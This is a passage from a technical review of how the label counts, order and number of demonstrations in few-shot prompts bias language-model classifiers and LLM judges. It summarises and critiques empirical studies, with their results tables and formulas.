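| OpenLlama 13B | 55% → 73% | 82% → 91% | 20% → 27% |
| MPT 30B | 64% → 82% | 91% → 100% | 20% → 47% |
| Falcon 40B | 55% → 91% | 73% → 100% | 33% → 53% |

The instruction made every model more robust on every dataset, mostly by improving predictions on the most lopsided prompts. Presumably, when an instruction states the task, the model relies less on the examples to infer it.

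Robustness was much lower with three classes. This may be partly due to the mixes chosen, since Gupta and colleagues tested only 15 of the possible mixes for COVID-5G, and some of those left out one or two classes.

The robustness score compares a model only with its own best result, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 100%. On BoolQ, where 62% of the correct answers are "Yes", always answering "Yes" has a weighted F1 of about 0.47. OpenLlama 7B averaged 0.44 even with the instruction, so its robustness score on this dataset is weak evidence of whether it can resist a skewed prompt.

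### Why label counts might matter

He, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning*, offer a mathematical account of majority-label bias. They treat texts as points scattered around two centres, one for each class, and work out what an ideal learner would conclude from the demonstrations. Before seeing any, this learner considers every possible share of positive texts equally likely. After n₊ positive and n₋ negative demonstrations, it expects the next text to be positive with probability

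$$\frac{n_+ + 1}{K + 2}$$

It combines this expectation with the text itself:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Positive} \mid x)}{P(\text{Negative} \mid x)} = \log N(x) + \log\frac{n_+ + 1}{n_- + 1}$$

N(x) measures how much better the text fits the positive class than the negative one, given both the demonstrations and what the learner knew from training. The equation has the same form as e(x) + b, with a b that depends on the label counts. For eight demonstrations, b takes these values:

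| Positive : negative | 4:4 | 5:3 | 6:2 | 7:1 | 8:0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 |

Suppose a mildly negative review has evidence of −1. With a 6:2 prompt, its total is −0.15 and the learner still labels it "Negative". With a 7:1 prompt, the total is 0.39 and the label changes to "Positive". b also rises by larger steps toward the end of the table, which fits Reif and Schwartz's finding that extreme imbalance causes most of the harm, although the formula has no sharp threshold.

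If seven of eight labeled texts are positive, an ideal learner correctly infers that the next one from the same source is probably positive too. This inference becomes a bias when the demonstrations have a different class mix from the texts to be classified, such as when someone picks mostly positive examples for a balanced test set.

He and colleagues also prove that as the share of one class in the prompt shrinks toward zero, so does accuracy on that class. They tested this prediction on film reviews with Pythia 6.9B and Llama-2 7B, using 50 demonstrations and repeating each test ten times. As the share of positive demonstrations rose from 0% to 100%, both models became more accurate on positive reviews and less accurate on negative ones, as expected from a shifted criterion. The result supports the prediction, but a model that copied common labels from its prompt would behave similarly.

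The formula ignores order, so it cannot explain recency bias. For three positive demonstrations followed by a negative one, it gives b = 0.69, which favours "Positive", but GPT-3 overwhelmingly answered "Negative".

Majority-label bias can also reverse. He and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial prompts in which exactly half the labels were positive. When they gave it only positive demonstrations, it usually answered "Negative", which moved the labels back toward an even split. They call this mean reversion. Ordinary language models do not learn from such controlled prompts, but the experiment shows that the direction of the effect can depend on the label patterns in the training data.

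### Why the studies disagree about imbalance

The GPT-3 results and the 197-task study disagree less than they seem to. With four demonstrations, the only unbalanced splits are 3:1 and 4:0, which leave one class with at most one example. Reif and Schwartz also found a strong effect when one class had at most one example. They found little effect at 6:2, which has the same proportions as 3:1 but two examples of the rarer class instead of one.

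This suggests that the number of examples of the rarer class may matter more than its share. The ideal-learner formula does not support this, since it gives a larger b for 6:2 (0.85) than for 3:1 (0.69). Another factor must therefore be involved, such as recency bias or a particular difficulty with labels that hardly appear in the prompt.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found that models can misclassify most examples of a class that is rare or absent in the demonstrations. Base models labeled short descriptions as "cat" or "dog" after eight demonstrations, and accuracy was measured only on descriptions of dogs. Qwen3-8B was 86% accurate with a balanced prompt, 42% with seven "cat" demonstrations and one "dog", and 0% with eight "cat" demonstrations. The other five models, with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, were at most 12% accurate when every demonstration was labeled "cat".

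A missing label also lowered accuracy in other versions of the prompt. In one with four animals, Liu left "dog" out of the demonstrations but kept the other three labels. Accuracy on dogs was 1% for Pythia 1B, 44% for Llama 3.2 1B and 46% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 78% to 92% when all four labels appeared. He concludes that the models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers.

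A single "dog" example at the end of the prompt raised accuracy on dogs from 0% to 100%, while the same one at the start had no effect. Liu therefore recommends ending a prompt with a correctly labelled example of a different class. But the test included only dogs, so a model that simply answered "dog" every time would also have scored 100%. GPT-3's response to a final negative example suggests that this is a risk.

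Differences in the prompts probably matter too. Reif and Schwartz included task instructions, while Liu's prompts contained only examples. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, task instructions made models more robust. In one instruction-tuned Llama model, the usual chat format reduced the gap between balanced and one-label prompts to 18 percentage points.

Reif and Schwartz's averages can hide a large shift in predictions. Suppose a model has recalls of 0.90 for class A and 0.50 for class B with a balanced prompt. A skew toward A might change these to 0.97 and 0.26, and an equal skew toward B might change them to 0.74 and 0.74. On a balanced test set, the model would then label 86% of the texts A with the skew toward A and 50% with the skew toward B. Yet its RSDs of 0.58 and zero would average 0.29, the same as for the balanced prompt. A skewed prompt can offset a bias the model already has,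 so half of the skewed prompts may look like improvements.

None of these studies varied the instructions, the number of examples and the model on the same texts, so how much of the disagreement each factor explains is unknown. Reporting the distribution of predicted labels separately for each direction of skew would make such comparisons easier.

### Order in balanced prompts

Equal numbers of examples do not prevent collapse, as Guo and Yuan's balanced "circle" and "square" prompts showed. With some other label pairs, the order of the demonstrations decided which label won. The table gives the share of texts that received the first label of a pair after eight demonstrations, except where noted:

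| Model and labels | Alternating | Grouped by class | Blocks of up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct, cat / dog | 82% | 17% | 47% |
| Llama-3, cat / dog | 100% | 89% | 57% (K = 12) |
| LLaDA-Base, safe / unsafe | 35% | 2% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5, safe / unsafe | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, "cat" stood for positive film reviews and "dog" for negative ones. LLaDA-Instruct switched from predicting mostly "cat" to mostly "dog" when the researchers grouped the same demonstrations by class. When they used blocks, it predicted the two labels almost equally often. In the last row, the bias was so strong that order made no difference.

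The reversal was most widespread with the labels "ancient" and "modern". With alternating demonstrations, three of the five models answered "ancient" for at least 93% of the texts, one leaned the same way, and Qwen3.5 was nearly even. With grouped demonstrations, all five collapsed to "modern". The results for this pair are less reliable than those for the others because they also changed between versions of the prompt and code.

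Recency bias could explain the grouped results, since the "modern" demonstrations came last, but not the shuffled results. The shuffled prompt with eight demonstrations ended with two "ancient" ones, yet both models tested with it, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, collapsed to "modern".

Results from prompts that alternate between the two labels contradict a simple recency bias more directly. These prompts end on the second label when the number of demonstrations, K, is even, and on the first when K is odd. An odd K also gives the first label one extra example, so recency and majority-label bias both predict more first-label answers. Guo and Yuan found the reverse in several models. With the labels "true" and "false", Llama-3 answered "true" for 79% to 91% of the texts when K was even and at least 10, but for only 28% to 44% when K was odd.

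Guo and Yuan do not explain this pattern. The models may partly continue the alternation, since the next label after "true, false, true" would be "false". A tendency to even out the label counts fits less well, because grouped prompts with an odd K also had one extra example of the first label but showed no such pattern.

No order of demonstrations was best at avoiding collapse overall. With the labels "positive" and "negative", predictions across the five models collapsed in 77 of 111 alternating conditions (69%) and 21 of 41 grouped ones (51%). But with "clean" and "toxic", iLLaDA labelled 43% of the texts "clean" after alternating demonstrations and only 1% after grouped ones.

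Random reordering had milder effects. Guo and Yuan took six combinations of model and label pair, some fully collapsed onto one label and some only leaning towards it, and tested each with ten new random orders of eight demonstrations. The favoured label stayed the same in all 60 cases. The reversals came from regular arrangements, which people are more likely to write than a random shuffle is to produce.

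Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, give a better idea of the typical effect on accuracy. They tested 14 open models and GPT-5 nano on several datasets, including news topics and encyclopedia entries. Each classification prompt had two demonstrations per class, or 8 to 28 in total. For each dataset, they used ten sets of demonstrations in ten random orders.

Across all tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 percentage points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when only the demonstrations changed. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more (2.3 points versus 2.0). With ten orders, a standard deviation of 2 points usually means a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst accuracy. Zhao and colleagues reported a much larger range of 39 points in GPT-3, but that was an extreme case from an older model with only four demonstrations. Li and colleagues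 measured only accuracy, not how much of the variation came from a shift toward particular labels.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests why recency bias is strong in some cases and absent in others. It examines attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. Some heads draw more heavily on late demonstrations, which changes a label's log-odds by 0.5 to 0.85 between the first position and the last. A group of 24 other heads, which the paper calls brakes, cancels this bias. With the brakes disabled, the model's predictions were biased toward whichever label came last.

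When both opposing groups of attention heads were active, reordering twelve demonstrations left the average result unchanged but moved the log-odds by more than 1 on half of the individual prompts. Recency bias may therefore depend on how completely the two groups cancel each other. A test that averages over many orders could miss this bias, but a user who settles on one prompt would be exposed to it.

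### Balancing and alternating the classes

The obvious precaution is to include the same number of examples of each class. Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, tested this in almost 10,000 runs with three instruction-tuned models on four datasets. Their method, Class-few-shot, puts one, two or three examples of each class in the prompt. They compared it with random samples of the same total size and repeated every test with ten random draws.

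The benefit was clearest for a rare class. In a set of tweets with four emotions, only 9% expressed optimism. These are the F1 scores for that class:

| Model | Random sample | Balanced, random order | Balanced, grouped, rarest class last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.568 | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.637 |

Balancing alone raised the score by 5 to 6 points in the two smaller models and by 1 point in the largest. Some of the gain probably came from ensuring that the prompt contained optimistic tweets. If 9% of the available examples express optimism, a random sample of four has none about 69% of the time, and a sample of twelve has none about a third of the time. Placing the optimistic tweets last raised the score slightly further, which is consistent with recency bias.

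Szczęsny and colleagues recommend alternating the classes and starting each round with the most common one to improve overall F1. Averaged over the four datasets, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.741 with this order and 0.726 with the same balanced demonstrations in random order. The other two models gained less than one point, and Mixtral did marginally better with the classes grouped.

The evidence for starting with the most common class is weak. Three of the four datasets have classes of equal or nearly equal size, so "most common first" mainly determines which label comes first and which comes last. About three quarters of the gain for Llama 3.1 8B came from one of these datasets, which tests sarcasm detection. On that dataset, the model scored 0.778 when the alternating prompt ended with a sarcastic example and 0.706 when it ended with a sincere one. The better order may have offset the model's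 existing bias toward one label on this task, in which case it may not help with other models or tasks.

### A model judge that shifts in one direction

Skewed demonstrations can also distort evaluations, as Ahmad and colleagues found when they tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge. The model decided whether another model's answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. Each prompt had four demonstrations, with one, two or three labelled "Yes" (accept) and the rest "No" (reject). The judge saw the same 200 answers from each of two datasets with every prompt, so only the demonstrations could change its verdicts. Two people also labelled the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

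| Yes : No in the prompt | NExT-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected | MSVD-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:3 | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2:2, first set | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2:2, second set | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3:1 | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
| Human verdict | 56.5% | | 63.5% | |

Skewing the demonstrations toward "Yes" raised the judge's acceptance rate to 29.5 percentage points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. An equal skew toward "No" did not lower acceptance. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that skewed demonstrations can inflate a judge's scores but, within the range they tested, cannot deflate them.

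The NExT-QA counts indicate that the 3:1 prompt changed the judge's criterion but left its sensitivity much the same. The criterion c was −1.12 with that prompt and between −0.16 and −0.08 with the other three. Sensitivity, d′, was 0.84 with the 3:1 prompt and between 0.43 and 0.93 with the others.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward accepting answers, so "Yes" demonstrations would add to this tendency, while "No" demonstrations would first have to cancel it. But in their results with balanced prompts, the judge accepted about as many answers as people did, and it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers about equally often, which gives this explanation little support. Many answers may instead have been just below the judge's threshold for acceptance, with few just above it. The judge's log-odds would distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers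 did not record them.

The evidence for the asymmetry also comes from only one set of demonstrations for each direction of skew. The 3:1 set had a different mix of question types from the others, although Ahmad and colleagues argue that this could not account for a jump of 20 to 30 points. They kept the order within each set fixed but did not report which label came last. With only four demonstrations in the prompt, the last label could affect predictions as much as the 3:1 split.

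With one demonstration per prompt, acceptance rates were also higher when the example was a "Yes" than when it was a "No". They averaged 61.0% on NExT-QA and 78.4% on MSVD-QA with a "Yes" example, compared with 55.9% and 71.0% with a "No" example. In these runs, which covered the full test sets, the model that wrote the answers also received the demonstrations, so the difference may not come entirely from the judge.

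The label of a single demonstration also matters in ordinary classification. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Most models, though not Mistral, did best when the single demonstration was labeled "entailment". On one dataset, a single demonstration made Phi-4's predictions collapse to one class.

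## How does the number of examples per class change the bias?

Increasing the number of examples per class in a balanced prompt gives a model more evidence about the task, but it can also strengthen the model's preference for one label. In studies that varied this number, collapse sometimes eased, sometimes got worse and sometimes switched to the other label.

Most of these studies report K, the total number of demonstrations, but comparing tasks requires k, the number per class. Eight demonstrations give k = 4 with two classes and k = 2 with four. With 14 classes, at least six have no example. Picking the eight at random from 14 equally common classes leaves nearly eight classes without an example on average.

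Randomly drawn prompts also tend to be better balanced when they contain more demonstrations. Reif and Schwartz found that most of the harm from imbalance occurs when a class has at most one example. With two equally common classes, the chance of drawing such a prompt is 63% for four demonstrations, 7% for eight and under 0.1% for sixteen. Part of any improvement from larger prompts may therefore come from better coverage of the classes.

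### From no examples to one

A single demonstration leaves every other class without an example. Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that the smallest GPT-3 model they tested, with 2.7 billion parameters, fell from 36.0% accuracy on the 14 classes of DBPedia with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. They attribute such drops to majority-label bias, because the model frequently repeated the class of its only example.

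A model that always repeated that class would be right on one text in 14, or 7.1%. Suppose the model repeated it on a share r of the texts and was as accurate as before on the rest. Then

$$0.360\,(1-r) + 0.071\,r = 0.259$$

which gives r ≈ 0.35. Repeating the class on about a third of the texts would be enough to explain the drop.

Repetition costs less when there are two classes of equal size, because the repeated label is right half the time. The small model's results fit this pattern. It lost accuracy on all four datasets with three or more classes and gained on both datasets with two. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five random sets of demonstrations:

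| Dataset (classes) | 2.7B model, K = 0 / 1 / 4 / 8 | 175B model, K = 0 / 1 / 4 / 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia topics (14) | 36.0 / 25.9 / 61.0 / 72.6 | 22.0 / 79.3 / 84.6 / 82.3 |
| Question types (6) | 31.0 / 24.3 / 25.8 / 29.3 | 47.4 / 57.7 / 60.2 / 45.6 |
| News topics (4) | 44.7 / 33.0 / 43.3 / 50.8 | 43.9 / 62.1 / 61.0 / 79.1 |
| Entailment, CB (3) | 44.6 / 33.8 / 43.5 / 43.9 | 30.4 / 50.9 / 45.2 / 59.6 |
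| Entailment, RTE (2) | 44.8 / 49.6 / 44.0 / 49.2 | 57.8 / 62.9 / 58.7 / 66.2 |
| Film reviews (2) | 57.2 / 67.3 / 59.1 / 54.0 | 71.6 / 93.3 / 93.6 / 95.6 |

The 175-billion-parameter model improved on all six datasets when given one example. On DBPedia, its accuracy rose from 22.0% to 79.3%. So even in 2021, a single example harmed only the smaller model.

The DBPedia results also show that a model can predict labels that appear in none of its demonstrations. Four demonstrations cover at most four of the 14 equally large classes, so a model that used only those labels could be at most 28.6% accurate, but the small model reached 61.0%. By contrast, Liu's base models, which saw only "cat" examples, rarely answered "dog".

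On film reviews, the small model's accuracy fell from 67.3% with one demonstration to 54.0% with eight, which is close to guessing. Correcting the same outputs for an estimated label prior raised accuracy to 79.1% with one demonstration and 82.0% with eight. The outputs therefore still contained usable evidence about the reviews, and the fall in raw accuracy came mainly from a stronger label bias.

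### From two to sixteen

Reif and Schwartz measured the bias itself with different numbers of demonstrations. With zero or two, every Llama-2 model they tested had an RSD (the relative spread of recall across classes) of at least 0.6, and the base models were near 0.9. With eight, RSD was around 0.4. Increasing the number from eight to sixteen gave little or no further improvement.

An RSD of 0.4 is still a large bias. On a balanced two-class task, RSD equals the difference between the two recalls divided by their sum. A model with 70% accuracy and an RSD of 0.4 has recalls of 0.98 and 0.42. At 60% accuracy and an RSD of 0.6, the recalls would be 0.96 and 0.24. From the second case to the first, RSD falls by a third, but the gap between the recalls shrinks by only 22%.

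BiasScore, the measure based on label probabilities, fell from as much as 0.25 without demonstrations to about 0.05 for the best model and setting.

These averages cover 279 tasks and can hide tasks on which extra examples do not help. Fei and colleagues (2023) tested three such tasks, which ask whether tweets are hateful, ironic or offensive. The table gives the average macro-F1 for the three tasks, out of 100:

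| Model | K = 0 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| GPT-3 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 48.0 |
| GPT-J, after correction | 65.9 | 64.2 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3, after correction | 61.4 | 61.8 | 63.1 |

Neither model did better with 16 demonstrations than with none. On the hate-speech task, the score was low and the predictions were also skewed. GPT-J predicted "hate" too often with each of three random sets of eight demonstrations.

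The corrected rows use the researchers' own method for removing domain-label bias. Correction raised every score, but the scores still changed little as K grew. So the extra examples neither removed the bias nor added much evidence. In GPT-3's film-review results, by contrast, correction revealed a gain that the bias had hidden.

### Every step up to thirty

Guo and Yuan provide the most detailed record for two classes. They tested three of their five models with every number of demonstrations from 0 to 30, and the other two with a selection. Thirty demonstrations correspond to k = 15. When the classes alternated and the labels were "safe" and "unsafe", the models showed four patterns:

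| Pattern | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed collapse | Qwen3.5 | Answered "safe" for at most 3% of texts at every K from 4 to 30 |
| Flip caused by the demonstrations | iLLaDA | Gave "safe" an average probability of 0.61 at K = 0, but never answered "safe" from K = 4 onward |
| Slow recovery | Llama-3 | The share favouring "safe" rose from about 12% to 45%, judged by label probabilities |
| Late reversal | LLaDA-Base | Answered "safe" for 60% of texts at K = 4 and 35% at K = 8, then leaned toward "safe" again at even K of 24 or more |

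From K = 4 onward, iLLaDA's results look the same as Qwen3.5's fixed collapse. Only the measurement without demonstrations shows that iLLaDA initially favoured the other label. LLaDA-Base flipped similarly with "moral" and "immoral". It favoured "moral" at first, but with 30 demonstrations its average log-odds were −8.62, which makes "immoral" about 5,500 times as likely.

More demonstrations could also cause new collapses. For ten pairs of opposites used with the same film reviews, LLaDA-Base collapsed on five pairs at K = 4 and on nine at K = 12, while iLLaDA never collapsed on more than three. More examples per class also worsened LLaDA-Instruct's bias when the "safe" and "unsafe" demonstrations were grouped by class. It answered "safe" for 20% of the texts at K = 12 and for only 5% at K = 30.

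Some collapses occurred at only a few values of K, the number of examples per class. With the labels "true" and "false", LLaDA-Base wrote "true" for only 4% to 20% of the texts at K = 5, 6 and 7, although classifying them by its label probabilities was 89% to 91% accurate. At K = 8, it wrote "true" for 41%. A study that tested only K = 8 and K = 16 would therefore miss the collapse at K = 6.

Models also learn the answer format from demonstrations, so the number of demonstrations affects whether they use the labels at all. With three to eight demonstrations in the prompt, LLaDA-Instruct answered 9% to 19% of the texts with a word outside the label pair, nearly always "neutral". This stopped by K = 24. When the labels were "right" and "left", Qwen3.5 gave other answers for 45% to 74% of the texts at small K, but at larger K it returned to the two labels and used them fairly evenly.

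The follow-up used four news topics, so 12 to 28 demonstrations meant only three to seven per class. In this range, 219 of 480 conditions (46%) collapsed when the label words were unrelated to the topics, such as colours or seasons. The 480 conditions include 180 from the two Dream models, which never wrote any of the labels. Among the other five models, 219 of 300 conditions (73%) collapsed.

### Why odd and even numbers give different results

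When the examples in a prompt alternated between two labels, Llama-3 predicted "true" less often if the total number of examples (K) was odd, even though "true" then had one extra example and labeled the last one. Guo and Yuan found the same odd-even effect with other models and labels.

With the labels "clean" and "toxic", iLLaDA answered "clean" for at most 5% of the texts when K was odd and for 18% to 99% when K was even. With "new" and "old", it favoured "new" at every even K tested and "old" at every odd K.

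According to He and colleagues' formula for an ideal learner, the extra example should have little effect. It should create a bias toward the first label of log(6/5), or 0.18, at K = 9 and log(16/15), or 0.06, at K = 29. In Llama-3, the average log-odds of "true" over "false" were between 3 and 4 at even K and near zero at odd K. The observed effect was therefore much larger than the formula predicts and in the opposite direction.

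If the models partly continue the alternation, as suggested above, the effect should grow as the sequence gets longer. The results for "valid" and "invalid" fit this prediction. In LLaDA-Base and iLLaDA, the swings between these labels began at the lowest K and grew stronger as K increased. Qwen3.5 showed them from about K = 20.

Guo and Yuan tested grouped prompts at every K from 5 to 14 and found no odd-even effect. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because grouping changes the position of nearly every demonstration. A better test would compare alternating prompts with randomly ordered ones that have the same label counts and last label.

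A balanced two-class prompt always has an even K, so the odd values matter little to a researcher who varies k. If the models do continue the alternation, every balanced prompt in this arrangement pushes them toward the first label, and a sweep over k would include that push at every step.

### Up to 160 examples

Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) use "over-prompting" in *The Few-shot Dilemma* to mean a decline in performance caused by too many examples. They had seven instruction-tuned models classify software requirements as functional (what a system does) or non-functional (qualities such as speed or security), using prompts with 0 to 160 examples. They took examples from each class in turn so that rare classes would be represented, and compared random selection with two methods that pick examples similar to the text being classified.

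On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and slowly got worse with more. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. These results are weighted F1 scores, which don't show whether the models leaned more toward one label or made more errors of both kinds.

Llama 3.2 3B showed the clearest sign of collapse. With more than 20 examples, it either answered only "functional" or seemed to answer at random. Even at its best number of examples, its recall was 98% for functional requirements and 24% for non-functional ones, compared with 94% and 96% for Llama 3.1 8B at its own best number.

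GPT-4o had a milder skew, with recalls of 99% and 88%. Tang and colleagues attribute its lean toward "functional" to unequal class sizes in the dataset. However, "functional" was the smaller class, and class sizes alone would not make recall unequal. These recalls are only for the number of examples per class that worked best for each model, so they show a skew but not how it changed with the number of examples.

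In a second experiment with 12 classes, Mistral's weighted F1 stayed steady as examples were added, while its macro-F1 rose and then fell. This suggests that the model got worse on rare classes when given many examples. Llama 3.2 3B tended to assign several classes to one requirement, and its performance dropped sharply beyond 80 examples.

When a program picks the most similar examples first, each added example is less similar to the text being classified than the one before it. A decline at 100 examples may therefore be due to less similar examples as well as a longer prompt.

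### Legal sentences and a misleading baseline

The largest reported decline in accuracy comes from Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026), in *LAMUS*, who used Llama-3-8B to classify sentences from Texas criminal cases by their role in a legal argument. The six roles included facts, legal rules and conclusions. The same kind of fixed example set served for all the sentences:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
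|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 67.23 | 65.07 | 66.15 | 64.91 | 65.53 | 60.43 | 59.04 | 53.94 |

The paper describes the decline as monotonic, but accuracy hardly changed between 5 and 40 demonstrations, and the clear drop came later. The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the number of demonstrations. In an earlier run with a different template, the same model's accuracy was 65.38% with no demonstrations and 50.54% with five. At K = 5, the two templates differed by 14.5 points, slightly more than the 13.3 points lost between 0 and 100 demonstrations.

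Accuracy alone does not show which labels the model overused. Of the 647 test sentences, 401 were facts, so always answering "Fact" would have been 62.0% accurate. The demonstrations came from a pool of 20 groups of five sentences, described as one per category, although the task has six categories. A model that inferred the class mix from these examples would answer "Fact" less often, and its accuracy could fall even while its recall for the rarer categories improved.

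Wang and colleagues suggest that the generic examples differed too much from the Texas cases, which could also explain the decline. Per-class recall at each number of examples would help separate the two explanations.

In one of the paper's results, every sentence seems to have received the same label. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 5.41% accurate with zero-shot, few-shot and step-by-step prompts, and 5.41% of the sentences (35 of 647) had the label "Others". The paper mentions parsing problems, so the program may have recorded unreadable answers as "Others". Otherwise, the model must have chosen that label almost every time.

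### Small numbers in applied tasks

Predictions can keep growing more skewed even after accuracy levels off. In *Evaluating Few-Shot Temporal Reasoning of LLMs for Human Activity Prediction*, Doctorarastoo, Flanigan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to predict what the single resident of a sensor-equipped home would do next. The prompts included up to ten past situations and the activities that followed.

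Accuracy peaked at 0.528 with two demonstrations and then stayed between about 0.519 and 0.526. Mean recall across activities fell from 0.264 with no demonstrations to about 0.233 with three and 0.203 with ten. The model therefore got worse at the rarer activities while doing well enough on the common ones to keep its accuracy steady. This is evidence of a skew, although identifying the favoured labels would require the recall and predicted share for each activity.

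Two of the paper's figures are unreliable. It gives zero-shot accuracy as both 0.494 and 0.454, so the size of the initial gain is uncertain. It also reports a macro-F1 of 0.517 with ten demonstrations, but a mean precision of 0.248 and a mean recall of 0.203. These three values cannot all be correct, because Opitz and Burst proved that macro-F1 cannot exceed the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall, which is 0.22 here.

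The skew may come from the class mix of the examples rather than their number. The program chose past situations that were similar to the current one and different from each other, but it did not balance the activities. If most of the matches came from common activities, a longer prompt would have contained more examples of them. Ten examples also could not cover all 11 activities in the dataset.

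In a test with spoken conversations, two examples were enough to change the answers substantially. Luque, Concina and colleagues (2026), in *The Eloquence submission for Task 2 of the Interspeech 2026 MLC-SLM challenge*, gave a 24-billion-parameter speech model, Voxtral, 9,470 multiple-choice questions about recordings:

| Demonstrations | A | B | C | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 26% | 9% | 2% | 0.743 |
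| Two, text only | 44% | 37% | 14% | 6% | 0.795 |
| Six, with audio | 43% | 37% | 14% | 6% | 0.810 |

Four of the six audio examples were for questions with four options and two were for questions with only A and B, so both sets had one example per class (k = 1). Two examples can show at most two letters, but B, C and D all became more common, so copying letters from the prompt cannot fully explain the change.

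Luque and colleagues do not give the true share of A, but the error rates limit its range, because a predicted share cannot differ from the true share by more than the overall error rate. Without examples, the model predicted A 63% of the time with an error rate of 25.7%, so the true share was at least about 37%. With six examples, it predicted A 43% of the time with an error rate of 19%, so the true share was at most 62%. The model therefore overused A when it had no examples, by between about 1 and 26 percentage points.

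### Why examples may fail to override a prior

Demonstrations can correct a preference only if the model changes its answers in response to them. In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) tested how far this happens when models identify emotions in social-media posts. A post can express several emotions, and annotators often disagree, so a model's existing associations may differ from a dataset's labels. The models ranged from Gemma 7B to Llama-2 70B and GPT-3.5.

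The researchers first ran each model with correctly labelled demonstrations, then replaced the labels with random ones, which contain no information about how the posts relate to the emotions. Any sensible answers in the second run must come mostly from associations the model already had, so the researchers treated them as an estimate of its prior knowledge.

Finally, they compared the answers from the correctly labelled prompts with both the true labels and the random-label answers. One of their measures was the Jaccard score, the number of emotions two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, "anger and disgust" and "anger and sadness" share one of three emotions, so the score is 0.33. The models' answers resembled their own random-label answers more than the true labels, and this effect was stronger in larger models.

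The result fits the idea that demonstrations often help a model recognise a familiar task without teaching it a new rule for assigning labels. If so, ten more examples might change little for such a task. But the random-label answers varied between runs about as much as the ordinary few-shot answers did, so they give only a rough estimate of any fixed prior. Some of the resemblance between the two could also come from their shared prompt format.

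The study measures resistance to the demonstrations, which is broader than label bias. A model could keep its prior definition of anger and still predict anger at the correct overall rate. In the formula e(x) + b, prior knowledge affects both the evidence term e(x) and the constant b.

A prior in favor of the model's usual interpretation of the task could produce some of Guo and Yuan's patterns. Suppose the model initially assigns that interpretation 1,000 times the probability of the one the examples support. If each example is twice as likely under the supported interpretation, ten examples bring the odds to about even, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This would look like slow recovery. If the examples are equally likely under both interpretations, adding more will not change the odds, and a collapse will persist. Such a prior cannot explain iLLaDA's flip to "unsafe", which requires the examples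 to introduce a bias of their own.

Later work suggests that the examples' relevance matters. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared three language models with simple classifiers trained only on the demonstrations in each prompt. One classifier takes a vote among the labels of the examples most similar to the text being classified. Because it uses no other information, it shows roughly how much the examples contain.

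On film reviews, the vote was 68% accurate with one example and 73% with 30. GPT-4o-mini was 92% accurate in both cases, so most of its ability must have come from earlier training. On a set of news topics, the vote and all three language models were 87% to 89% accurate with 30 examples. Across the datasets, the language models agreed more with the simple classifiers when the examples were more relevant to the text. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that models fall back on prior knowledge when the examples help little.

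The evidence for this explanation is a correlation between relevance and agreement. Prior knowledge did not always help. On a dataset of offensive and harmless prompts, Qwen-7B-Chat was 44% accurate with 20 examples, while the vote was 79% accurate. Most of the prompts were offensive, so a classifier that favours "offensive" can have high accuracy. The figures show that the model did not follow its examples closely, but they do not show which classifier had more even recall across the two classes.

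### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of k, an experiment would have to keep the model, label words, prompt wording and test texts the same, and give every class exactly k examples. Several other conditions follow from the problems in the existing studies:

- Larger prompts should contain all the examples from the smaller ones, so that a change in results cannot come from replacing them. The experiment should then repeat the whole series with several independent sets of examples.
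- The method of choosing examples should not make later ones less similar to the text. A random draw within each class would avoid this.
- Each value of k should have many random orders, with every class in last place equally often. This would prevent recency bias or a continued alternation from looking like an effect of k.
- A control prompt should contain the same amount of unlabelled text, because adding examples also makes the prompt longer. No prompt should lose examples by exceeding a length limit.
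- The zero-shot prompt should name the labels, or the first example will teach the answer format as well as the task.

The number of classes needs a separate comparison. With 24 examples in total, the number per class (k) is 12 for two classes, 6 for four and 2 for twelve. Comparing these prompts with ones that keep k at 2 would show whether the bias depends on k or on the total length of the prompt.

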